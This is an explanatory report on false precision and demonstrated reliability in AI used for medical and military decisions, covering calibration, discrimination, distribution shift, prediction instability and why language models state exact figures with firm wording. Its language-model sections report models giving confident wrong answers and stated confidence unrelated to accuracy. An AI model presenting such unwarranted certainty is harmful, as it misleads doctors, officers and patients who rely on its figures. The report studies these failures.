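# False Precision and Demonstrated Reliability in AI Used for High-Stakes Decisions

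## What precision, accuracy, calibration and reliability mean

False precision is more detail or certainty in a statement than the evidence supports. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can produce a lot of it because many attach an exact figure or firm wording to every output. A diagnostic program returns a 12.4% risk of cancer, an image classifier labels a vehicle with a score of 97%, and a chatbot gives a dose to the milligram. Some of these figures deserve belief, but a doctor or an officer cannot tell which from the figure alone. Someone has to compare many of the system's outputs with the truth under stated conditions.

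In 2021, the US Air Force compared an experimental target-recognition program's confidence with its accuracy. The program had performed well with data from a sensor that viewed the target area at an oblique angle and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight overhead. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, as saying the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The program's own confidence was 90%. Simpson found this overconfidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and he blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

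The evidence is one officer's spoken account. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) relayed the story that December, but Defense One cites no test report and gives neither the number of images nor the rule for counting a correct detection. The viewing angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the angle alone may not explain the drop. The 90% could be an average score or the share of cases in which the program scored above some cut-off. The test is a very weak measure of how targeting software performs today.

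Someone relying only on the scores would have expected about ten errors in every hundred detections, but there were about seventy-five. Describing exactly what went wrong requires several words that people ordinarily use with almost the same meaning.

### Precision and accuracy

"Precision" has two ordinary senses. One is fineness of detail, in which 7.3% is more precise than "about 7%". The other is repeatability, meaning that the same input gives the same output each time.

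The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement science, defines *measurement precision* as the closeness of agreement among repeated measurements of the same or similar objects under specified conditions. Laboratories usually express it as a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation. JCGM's narrower term, *measurement repeatability*, roughly means precision when the same operator repeats the same procedure with the same instrument over a short time.

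The nearest metrological term for fineness of detail is resolution, which JCGM's *resolution* entry defines as the smallest change in the measured quantity that perceptibly changes the reading. Resolution depends on the instrument, not on how many digits it displays. A bathroom scale that shows grams but responds only to changes of a hundred grams has a resolution of a hundred grams, and its last two digits carry no information. Much false precision in AI is of this kind, because a programmer can print a score to any number of decimal places.

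Accuracy is closeness to the truth. According to JCGM's *measurement accuracy* entry, it has no numerical value, but one measurement is more accurate than another when its error is smaller. A related term, trueness, applies to the average of infinitely many repeated measurements. According to JCGM's *measurement trueness* entry, it depends on systematic error and not on random error. A scale that always reads three kilograms too heavy is highly repeatable, but averaging more readings won't bring the result closer to the right weight.

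AI systems can also be consistently wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. They ran each task five times and scored its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures give a score of 1, while three successes and two failures give 0.04. An agent that fails every task in every run is therefore perfectly consistent by definition, which is a good reason never to read consistency alone.

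In machine learning, unlike in metrology, accuracy is a number. It is the share of cases that the system classifies correctly. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. The paper uses data from 894 women and counts an estimate of 10% or more as high risk. Of the 578 women in the high-risk group, 414 had a malignant tumour, as did 20 of the 316 in the low-risk group. ADNEX therefore classified 710 women correctly (414 with malignant tumours and 296 without), an accuracy of 79%.

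Machine-learning researchers also use "precision" for the share of positive calls that are correct, here 414 out of 578, or 72%. From here on, this report uses the medical name for that share, positive predictive value, and keeps "precision" for the measurement senses, which concern decimal places and repeatability.

### Calibration and discrimination

Accuracy treats each output as right or wrong. A percentage score needs a different check, because a 30% risk is neither right nor wrong for a single patient. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given 80% confidence, about 80% are right, and of the patients given a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 have or develop the disease. Put formally, for every value x, the event occurs in a proportion x of the cases that receive the score x. (In metrology calibration is something people do to an instrument, relating its readings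 to known standards. The AI sense is a property that a system has or lacks.)

Discrimination is how well the scores separate cases that turn out differently, whatever the scores' absolute level. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a disease, this is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has it scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

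A tool that gives every patient a risk of 7.3%, in a population where 7.3% fall ill, is perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives the same score to patients who will fall ill and patients who won't, so it can't help a doctor decide whom to treat. A doctor who sees only one patient's printout might well miss this, because "7.3%" looks as if it was calculated for that patient.

The decimal in 7.3% may also be more precise than the data support. If the figure came from 1,000 patients, 73 of whom fell ill, the usual 95% confidence interval is roughly 5.7% to 8.9%. The ".3" implies that the rate is known to within 0.05 percentage points, and estimating a rate of this size that precisely takes about a million patients.

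A model can also rank patients well but give them inaccurate probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, because the women would stay in the same order, but even a woman at extreme risk would fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery. The real ADNEX mildly underestimated risk. Its AUROC was 0.91, which is very good, but its probabilities added up to only about 353 malignant tumours, while 434 women had one.

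Such errors change who gets treated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had tested on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771. NICE Framingham had 0.776, so it ranked patients very slightly better, but it overestimated their risk. If treatment started at a risk of 20%, doctors using QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and doctors using NICE Framingham would select 206. A health service that compared the models on discrimination alone would have chosen NICE Framingham and treated nearly twice as many men. Researchers often report discrimination alone. The cardiac surgery review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* notes that calibration is the measure most commonly omitted from studies of machine-learning prediction models.

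Accuracy can even fall when calibration improves. In the 2024 paper, correcting ADNEX's probabilities to fit the new patients made them more reliable but lowered the classification accuracy at the 10% threshold. ADNEX had been underestimating risk, so the correction moved more women above the threshold, correctly flagging more malignant tumours but also wrongly flagging more benign ones.

Even when a model does well on both calibration and discrimination, its estimate for one person may be much less certain than it looks, because both properties describe groups of cases. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) fitted five common types of model to the same 6,087 patients with leg symptoms. Each model used the same six facts about a patient to estimate the chance of a blood clot called a deep vein thrombosis. The AUROCs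 all fell between 0.81 and 0.84. For one patient, the five estimates were 0.00, 0.011, 0.012, 0.028 and 0.10, and the threshold for suspecting a clot was 0.02. For another patient, the estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.37.

Some of that spread comes from miscalibration. The two models with the lowest AUROCs were visibly miscalibrated, and they also produced the most extreme figures for the first patient. But the other three disagreed as well. Two versions of logistic regression, a standard statistical method, had the same AUROC of 0.84, yet at the 2% threshold one flagged every patient in the dataset and the other cleared about a quarter of them. The patients were the same, so the difference came from the modeller's choice of technique. Someone who reads "1.1%" off a screen sees none of this, and the third decimal place in 0.011 is a clear case of false precision.

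### Reliability

Everything so far describes outputs at one moment, on one set of cases. Reliability adds time and conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), takes its definition from an international standard: the ability of an item to perform as required, without failure, for a given period and under given conditions. (Statisticians also call a calibration plot a "reliability diagram", which is unfortunate, because a good one establishes only calibration.)

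A claim of reliability is meaningful only if it specifies each part of that definition. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) calls for a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence, which it says stays valid only while those conditions remain materially the same. The paper also says the definition should cover the whole system around the model. In one of its examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it. The repair is wrong even though no single component has obviously broken.

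Pan and colleagues define failure more broadly than most. They count a correct answer as a failure if it rests on unsound reasoning, and they count it as a success when a system recognises that its reasoning is unsupported and passes the case to a human. The first criterion is more contestable than the second, since a patient with the right diagnosis may not care how the program reached it. But an answer that was right by luck is poor evidence that the next one will be right.

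Rabanser and colleagues break reliability into four parts: consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions vary, predictability (which includes both calibration and discrimination) and safety, meaning limits on how bad the failures are. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks and found that overall reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Calibration had improved noticeably. Discrimination had improved on simulated customer service but not on GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Like the 7.3% tool, an agent with good calibration but poor discrimination may have an average confidence that matches its average success, while its confidence on a particular task gives little indication of whether it will fail that task. These results are only suggestive, because the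 study used just two task sets and the customer-service results come from only 26 tasks.

These distinctions would be largely redundant for a system that is always right, since it would succeed on every run and have no failures to predict, although it could still be miscalibrated if it reported 80% confidence in its answers. For a system that is right 90% of the time, it matters a great deal which 10% of its answers are wrong and whether anyone can predict them. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant and an unacceptable autonomous system.

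### Apparent and demonstrated reliability

Apparent reliability is how dependable a system seems from the exact numbers, high scores or fluent wording in its outputs. Demonstrated reliability is the rate of correct performance measured by testing under stated conditions, with its margin of error. In Simpson's example, the apparent reliability was 90% and the demonstrated reliability, on the overhead data, was about 25%. Somebody could measure the lower figure only by checking the program against a reference standard, which is the best available determination of the truth (here, where the missiles really were).

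A system with no demonstrated reliability may still be excellent, because the phrase describes only the evidence about it. Reliability demonstrated under one set of conditions may also not carry over to another. The Air Force program had done well at the oblique angle, but that record was no help after a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use.

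The distinction between apparent and demonstrated reliability hardly matters for many purposes. A programmer who uses an AI coding assistant reads the suggestion, runs it, and finds many of the mistakes within minutes and with little effort. Ordinary use is therefore a rough, continuous test, and the programmer soon adjusts their view of the assistant's reliability to match experience.

That correction weakens when errors do serious harm, because people cannot risk making them in order to learn, and also because a good average can hide the errors that matter. Using the 10% threshold for ADNEX means treating one missed malignancy as nine times as bad as one needless advanced operation, whereas plain accuracy gives both errors equal weight. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because behaviour that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1% would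 still average out to a respectable score.

Personal experience is also a poor guide to how often rare errors occur. Suppose a diagnostic tool fails badly once in 1,000 uses on average. A doctor who has used it 200 times has an 82% chance of having seen no such failure. With a tool ten times safer, the chance is 98%. Most doctors with this much experience of either tool could truthfully report no bad failures, even though one tool fails ten times as often as the other.

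Some errors surface late. A ten-year heart-risk score takes ten years to check, so a practice that adopted NICE Framingham could not have quickly noticed from its own patients that fewer than one in five of those scored at 20% were falling ill. By the time the outcomes were known, the practice would have treated many of those patients. A low rate of heart disease among them could then mean either that the scores had been too high or that the treatment had worked.

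## How classifiers and risk models produce percentage scores

A classifier assigns an input to one of several classes, and a risk model estimates the probability of an event such as a disease. Most compute raw scores from the input, then use a fixed formula to convert those scores into percentages. The formula produces tidy percentages from any raw scores, so the accuracy of the percentages depends on how well the model was trained to produce the scores.

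### From raw scores to percentages

An image classifier might have three classes: tank, truck and bus. It receives an image as a list of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. The classifier is usually a neural network, which multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums, and repeats this through many layers. Its developers set the weights earlier by training the network on labelled images. The last layer gives one raw score, or logit, for each class. A raw score has no unit and can be any number, positive or negative.

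A formula called softmax turns the raw scores into percentages. For n classes with raw scores z₁ to zₙ, the share of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the shares add up to 1. Here is the calculation for raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, and again with each raw score doubled.

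| Class | Raw score | exp | Share | Doubled score | exp | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 4 | 54.60 | 93.6% | 8 | 2,980.96 | 99.7% |
| Truck | 1 | 2.72 | 4.7% | 2 | 7.39 | 0.2% |
| Bus | 0 | 1.00 | 1.7% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03% |

Rounded to whole numbers, the first set of shares is 94%, 5% and 2%. Doubling the raw scores raises the top share to 99.7% without changing the ranking. Both sets therefore get the same result on a test that counts only right and wrong answers, so a developer could use either without losing accuracy. However, someone reading the top percentage would expect about six errors in a hundred from the first set and three in a thousand from the second.

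Risk models usually predict a yes-or-no outcome, so they compute only one raw score, z. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns z into a probability. (This is softmax with two classes, where one class's raw score is fixed at 0.) In logistic regression, z is a weighted sum of facts about the patient, such as age and test results, plus a constant. A z of −1.955 becomes a risk of 12.4%.

Some models get their probabilities in other ways. In the blood-clot study by Yusufujiang and colleagues, one of the five models was a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and its probability was the share of trees that voted for a clot. A score of 0.00 meant that almost no trees had voted for a clot, not that a clot was impossible. Another model, a support vector machine, draws a boundary between two groups, and a separate regression model converted its output into a probability.

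### Inputs that belong to none of the classes

Softmax divides by the total, so the classifier's shares for tank, truck and bus add up to 100% whatever the image contains, even a cow. A third each would be a sensible output for a cow, but it requires three equal raw scores, and training on tanks, trucks and buses does nothing to make them equal.

Softmax percentages also depend only on the gaps between the raw scores, not on their overall level. Raw scores of −6, −9 and −10 give a tank the same 94% as 4, 1 and 0. If an object matched every class poorly and all three raw scores were lower as a result, the percentages would not reveal it. At best, the 94% is the probability that the object is a tank, assuming it is a tank, a truck or a bus.

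Developers can avoid forcing the percentages to add up to 100 by giving each class its own logistic output, so all of them can be low at once. They can also add an "other" class. Both changes make a sensible answer possible, but the network may still give a high score to an object unlike anything in its training data.

### How training pushes scores towards the extremes

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. The usual loss for one image is −ln(p), where p is the share that the network gives the correct class. If the image is a tank, raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give a loss of 0.066, and doubling the scores reduces the loss to 0.003. Training therefore tends to widen the gap between the scores even when the network already classifies the image correctly.

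When the network is wrong, higher confidence increases the loss. If the vehicle is actually a truck, doubling the raw scores raises the loss from 3.1 to 6.0. Across enough varied cases the two effects should balance, and the expected loss is lowest when the network gives the true probabilities. But a large network can learn to classify almost every training image correctly. With so few mistakes to offset the benefit of higher confidence, the loss keeps falling as confidence rises towards 100%. The network makes more mistakes on new images, but its confidence still reflects its near-perfect accuracy on the training images.

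The best-known evidence that modern neural networks can be overconfident comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). The paper measures expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The calculation groups test cases by confidence, finds the gap in each group, and gives larger groups more weight in the average. On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, LeNet, an old five-layer network, had a calibration error of 4.85%. ResNet-110, a much deeper network, was more accurate, but its calibration error was 16.53% and its confidence was well above its accuracy.

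Guo and colleagues also tracked a version of the deep network during training. Toward the end, its probabilities got worse, as measured by its loss on test images, even though the share of those images it misclassified fell from 29% to 27%. Calibration error also grew when they made networks deeper or wider, or weakened a penalty that keeps the weights small. These results fit the explanation above, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have established the cause.

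Later work doesn't support applying the 2017 finding to neural networks in general, though people still often do. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found no general trend for newer or more accurate image models to be worse calibrated. Some of the best calibrated were vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches instead of using convolutions (sliding filters) as LeNet and ResNet do. *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022) distinguished overconfidence from underconfidence, which the usual calibration measure doesn't do. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the convolutional networks it tested were overconfident and the transformers were underconfident. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) also reported underconfidence in many leading image models.

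*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that the newest architectures it tested on ImageNet were also underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 0.094, or 9.4 percentage points, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an error of 0.038. ConvNeXt is convolutional, so architecture type can't be the whole explanation. Heavy pretraining and other changes in training methods may be responsible, but the study did not separate their effects.

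The ImageNet pattern also did not hold on four sets of medical images, where the convolutional networks, old and new, were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers. A buyer therefore can't tell from a medical classifier's age or architecture whether its 90% scores are too high or too low.

### Why scores can stay high when the data change

A network's weights normally stay the same when it is used at a new hospital or with a new sensor. It computes raw scores from the new images the same way, and neither softmax nor the logistic function compares those images with the training data. If a feature that accompanied a disease in training appears in a new image for some other reason, it still raises the score. Something similar probably happened in the Air Force test, where confidence stayed at 90% on overhead images that the program mostly got wrong.

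Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on 191,027 frontal chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. The networks gave separate probabilities for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). To study the effect of a change of hospital, the researchers tested both networks on 202 other CheXpert images and about 1,800 from MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital system.

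| Network and condition | AUROC on CheXpert | AUROC on MIMIC-CXR | Average confidence when wrong on MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, collapsed lung | 0.914 | 0.836 | 83% |
| DenseNet-121, collapsed lung | 0.935 | 0.810 | 79% |
| ResNet-50, fluid | 0.932 | 0.855 | 72% |
| DenseNet-121, fluid | 0.926 | 0.853 | 70% |

Discrimination fell in all four cases. The CheXpert test set is small, and the two confidence intervals for ResNet-50 on collapsed lungs overlap, but the other three drops are clear. The two networks also switched rank on collapsed lungs when tested on outside data, although the difference between them was within the margin of error on both datasets.

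High average confidence when wrong, shown in the last column, does not by itself indicate poor calibration. The lowest possible confidence in a yes-or-no answer is 50%, and even a perfectly calibrated model makes some confident mistakes. For collapsed lungs, ResNet-50's average confidence when wrong was 83%, but its overall calibration error on the new images was only 0.022. The clearest miscalibration was in its scores for fluid, which had an error of 0.181, meaning that its confidence and accuracy differed by about 18 percentage points on average.

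Heat maps of the image areas that most influenced DenseNet-121's scores suggest how the network went wrong. In 15 of the 18 cases where it correctly gave a collapsed lung a probability of at least 90%, the key area was the upper right lung. The same area was key in all eight of its false alarms at that level. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many collapsed lungs in the training data resulted from medical procedures, such as inserting a catheter on the right side, and that the network had learned the location instead of the disease. Eight false alarms are too few to prove this, but it explains how a score could stay high with no collapsed lung in the image.

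When a network moves between hospitals, the patients, equipment and labelling habits change together. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the scanner in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*. They took 384 glass slides of breast tumours, each from a different patient at one Stockholm hospital, and scanned every slide on five machines. They built models on 14 pretrained image networks to predict features such as tumour grade. AUROC stayed broadly similar across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted, so the same tissue could fall on different sides of a fixed threshold.

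Agreement between the classifications from the five scanners ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the network and the task, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two scanners of the same model gave nearly identical probabilities. Larger and newer networks were not reliably more consistent, and the most consistent networks were not the most accurate. If a hospital replaces its scanner, the meaning of a 60% score could therefore change even if the network's AUROC stays the same.

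A score can become wrong when the patient population changes, even if the images look the same. Suppose a score of 50% is correct at a clinic where 20% of patients have a disease. The finding behind that score raised the odds of disease fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. At a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, the same finding raises the odds from 1:19 to 4:19, which is a probability of about 17%. The model would still output 50%, because the image contains no information about how common the disease is locally.

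This may partly explain a result in *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, which tested skin-lesion classifiers on a collection with a very different mix of lesions. Balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, fell by an average of 25 percentage points, to between 40% and 48%, while AUROC remained between 0.80 and 0.84. The classifiers could still rank the images fairly well, but the cut-offs between classes did not suit the new collection.

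A model's confidence can remain useful on data that differ from its training data. Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026), in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, trained three types of network to outline liver tumours on scans from 103 patients, almost none of whom had small tumours. In outside datasets covering 133 patients, the networks missed small tumours in roughly two of three cases. All three were poorly calibrated, but their confidence tended to be lower where their outlines were worse, so a hospital could use it to choose which scans a radiologist should review.

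Distribution shift can also reduce calibration error. Hekler and colleagues tested their networks on 97 altered or newly collected versions of ImageNet and found that confidence generally rose relative to accuracy. This made the older networks more overconfident but brought the newer ones, which had been underconfident, closer to good calibration. On skin images, the newer networks lost this advantage, and calibration error rose along with the error rate for every architecture. They concluded that the newer networks' robustness came from extensive pretraining on similar photographs, which few medical applications can match.

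### Equally accurate models can disagree about the same person

A person's score can change when a neural network is retrained on the same data with a different random seed, a number with no medical meaning. The seed sets the network's starting weights and the order in which it works through the training cases. A large network can fit the same data about equally well with many different sets of weights, and the seed helps determine which set it ends up with. Researchers call the resulting disagreement between models' scores predictive multiplicity, or instability.

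In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) measured the instability of individual predictions by training each of several models 100 times. They began with simulated patients, whose true risks they knew. With a new sample of 500 training cases for each run, logistic regression averaged 73.4% accuracy on 10,000 test cases and a two-layer neural network averaged 73.0%, so the two would look about equal in an ordinary comparison.

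The risk estimates for individuals varied much more. For people whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, the middle 95% of estimates typically spanned 26 percentage points for logistic regression and 49 for the network. One version of the network could estimate such a person's risk at 25%, while another version estimated it at 70%. With 5,000 training cases, the ranges narrowed to 8 points for logistic regression and 15 for the network.

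Miller and Blume then kept the 500 training cases fixed and changed only the seed. The logistic regression's estimates didn't change, because its standard fitting method always reaches the same answer. The network's estimates for the same group still varied by about 14 points. The paper describes the seed's effect as comparable to that of a new sample, which overstates it at this sample size, since 14 points is less than a third of the 49 points seen with new samples. But 14 points is still a large variation to come from something unrelated to the patient.

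The variation affects treatment only when it moves a patient's estimate across the treatment threshold. In real data on deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, the network's estimates varied most for high-risk patients, but many of those estimates stayed above the threshold of about 7% in every version. Decisions changed mainly for patients near the threshold.

More data narrows the range of estimates only if everything else about the model stays fixed. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) used many versions of a model to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant for the same 100 patients. They defined 594 ways to build the model, which differed in technique, in how to measure the tumour or handle missing data, and in whether the training patients came from Leuven, Rome or Malmö. They built each version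 with 100 random training samples, making 59,400 models for each sample size.

When only the training sample varied, the middle 95% of a patient's estimates spanned an average of 22 percentage points with 400 training patients and 4 points with 10,000. When the method and the hospital varied too, the range with 10,000 training patients averaged 39 points and was 99 points for one patient. The models' average AUROC was 0.92 to 0.93, which most hospitals would consider very good.

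The 39-point range covers all the ovarian cancer models, some of which were probably better than others, so it is not a margin of error for any one of them. The larger training sets were also synthetic, generated from real patients' records. But every model used the same six facts about each patient, and a different choice of facts could have widened the range further. Even the 4-point range, the most favourable result here, is far too wide to support the decimal in "12.4%".

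The problem is older than modern AI. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) describes a study that applied four models of death after coronary bypass surgery to 868 patients. The models' estimates differed so much that the researchers called it risky to use them for individuals. Models can disagree partly because one person belongs to many groups. A 60-year-old smoker with diabetes has one risk as a 60-year-old, another as a smoker and a third as a diabetic smoker of 60, and no fact about the patient determines which group is the right one. A model's inputs define the group it uses, and the "individual" risk it reports is the rate in that group.

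Barreñada and colleagues argue that such a model is still worth using if decisions based on it benefit patients overall, and that doctors should discuss the uncertainty with each patient. That seems right, but two hospitals could each adopt a model that helps their patients overall and still differ on whether to recommend surgery to the same woman. When the models were trained on 10,000 patients and the threshold for surgery was a 10% risk, an average of 11% of them classified a given woman differently from the majority.

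## Why language models give exact figures and sound certain

A classifier that labels a vehicle "tank, 94%" at least displays a score. A language model that writes "the recommended dose is 250 mg" has also calculated probabilities for many alternatives, but the sentence doesn't show them. The wording is equally firm whether 250 was far more probable than any other figure or only slightly more probable.

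### How a model writes a number

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or short groups of digits. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) therefore defines a language model as simply a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it.

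Suppose a doctor asks about a drug, and the model has written "The recommended dose is". These are invented probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | Probability | What the doctor reads |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 40% | The recommended dose is 250 mg. |
| 200 | 20% | The recommended dose is 200 mg. |
| 300 | 15% | The recommended dose is 300 mg. |
| 125 | 15% | The recommended dose is 125 mg. |
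| 500 | 10% | The recommended dose is 500 mg. |

If the program always picks the most likely token, every doctor who asks will read "250 mg". The model gave a combined probability of 60% to other doses, including half and twice that amount, but the doctor doesn't see them. The sentence would be the same if the model had given 250 a probability of 99%. Many chatbots instead pick the token at random according to the probabilities, so 60% of doctors would read a dose other than 250 mg, in equally firm wording.

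An exact figure is no harder for a language model to produce than a vague one. "About 250 mg" takes one more token than "250 mg", and "between 125 and 500 mg" takes several more. When a pharmacist quotes a dose to the milligram, the precision suggests that they looked it up, but a model does the same amount of computation for each token whether or not its training data contained the answer. The model also writes "about" one step before it calculates the probabilities in the table, so the word can't be based on them.

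Decimal places arise in the same way. If a model gives "12" a probability of 50%, a decimal point after it 90%, and a "4" after that 30%, the probability of "12.4" is 13.5%. Some digit almost always follows a decimal point, so the model will print a digit even if all ten are about equally likely.

Some exact figures are well founded. Many current systems can run code or query a database and copy the result into their answer, and such a figure is as reliable as the data and the code or query that produced it.

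A model's probabilities can be well calibrated even when the statements printed from them are false. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual loss pushes a model towards a basic form of calibration during this stage. For a birthday that the training text never mentions, a calibrated model would spread its probability over all 365 dates. The program would still print one date, which would be wrong 364 times out of 365.

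Kalai and colleagues turn this into a general inequality. They use the language model to sort a mixture of statements, half of them true and half random false ones, by accepting any statement whose probability exceeds a threshold. The model generates false statements at a rate at least about twice its error rate at sorting, if it is calibrated and false statements far outnumber true ones. For arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, the result depends on how often each fact appears in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often.

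Despite the inequality, a finished product can avoid false answers by declining to answer. Further training is supposed to teach models to do this, but it often hasn't. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

### Three signals of confidence

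Token probabilities are the most direct way to recover the uncertainty that an answer leaves out. In the example, someone with access to them would see the 40%. They can be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but they are harder to interpret on other questions because they measure the probability of a particular wording. For example, "250 mg" and "0.25 g" are the same dose, but the model would split that dose's probability between them.

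Token probabilities can also be far too high. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) tested three small models on maths problems and found that the probability of the final answer had a calibration error of at least 68 percentage points. This is probably because the answer follows almost automatically from the working the model has already written, even if that working is wrong. Most users can't check this because most commercial systems don't reveal token probabilities.

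Measuring agreement among repeated samples requires no such access. A user asks the same question many times and counts how often each answer comes back. In the dose example, random draws would return 250 mg about 40 times in 100. This method can count different wordings of the same answer together, but it takes many times the computation, and it fails when a model is consistently wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, although the word has only one.

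Stated confidence, the confidence a model reports when asked, is the easiest signal to obtain and the only one most users ever see. But a model writes "90%" in the same way as it writes "250 mg", so the percentage is one more exact figure that someone has to check. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that training on text teaches a language model how people express confidence, but not how often that confidence is justified. All three are affiliated with a company that promotes a rival type of model, and experiments on the inner workings of models show that their claim is too strong.

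*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the three signals in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on 1,000 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability across possible first tokens scored 0.701. Repeated sampling scored 0.999, but the comparison is unfair because Cacioli counted how many of ten samples were correct, which requires the answer key. A doctor with a real question can only check how much the samples agree.

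The gap between stated confidence and token probabilities was much smaller in a larger model from the same family. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, report an AUROC of 0.71 for the stated confidence of Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions and 0.75 for its token probabilities. The prompts also differed, so size may not fully explain the smaller gap.

### An internal signal of accuracy

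While a network processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions along which some property varies. In March 2026, Miao and Ungar used this method to test whether language models' activations contain better information about the models' accuracy than their output does.

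Researchers had Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B try each question 50 times to measure how often each model answered it correctly. They then fitted a probe, a simple linear formula that predicts this success rate from the model's activations. In the Qwen model, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt asked for an answer without mentioning confidence.

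A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate itself. Miao and Ungar compared the directions of the two probes by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the direction that best predicted whether the model would be right was almost unrelated to the one that best predicted its stated confidence.

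They also controlled stated confidence directly. They derived a confidence direction from the model's activations and added different multiples of it while the model was rating itself, not while it was solving the problems. Mistral's average stated confidence on the same maths problems went from 23% to 99%.

The near-zero cosine is weaker evidence than it looks for Miao and Ungar's conclusion that overconfidence is a "readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the result shows that the signals are unrelated but doesn't show that they conflict. The probes also used different prompts, one asking for an answer and the other for a rating, which may have separated the directions.

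When Miao and Ungar calculated the directions another way, the similarity reached +0.26 with a prompt for a rating alone and fell as low as −0.63 with a prompt for a rating and a solution together. The relationship evidently depends a lot on the prompt. All three models are also far smaller than the leading ones.

Cacioli's results support the idea of a readout failure. A probe on the activations of Gemma 3 4B separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.805, against 0.554 for the model's stated confidence.

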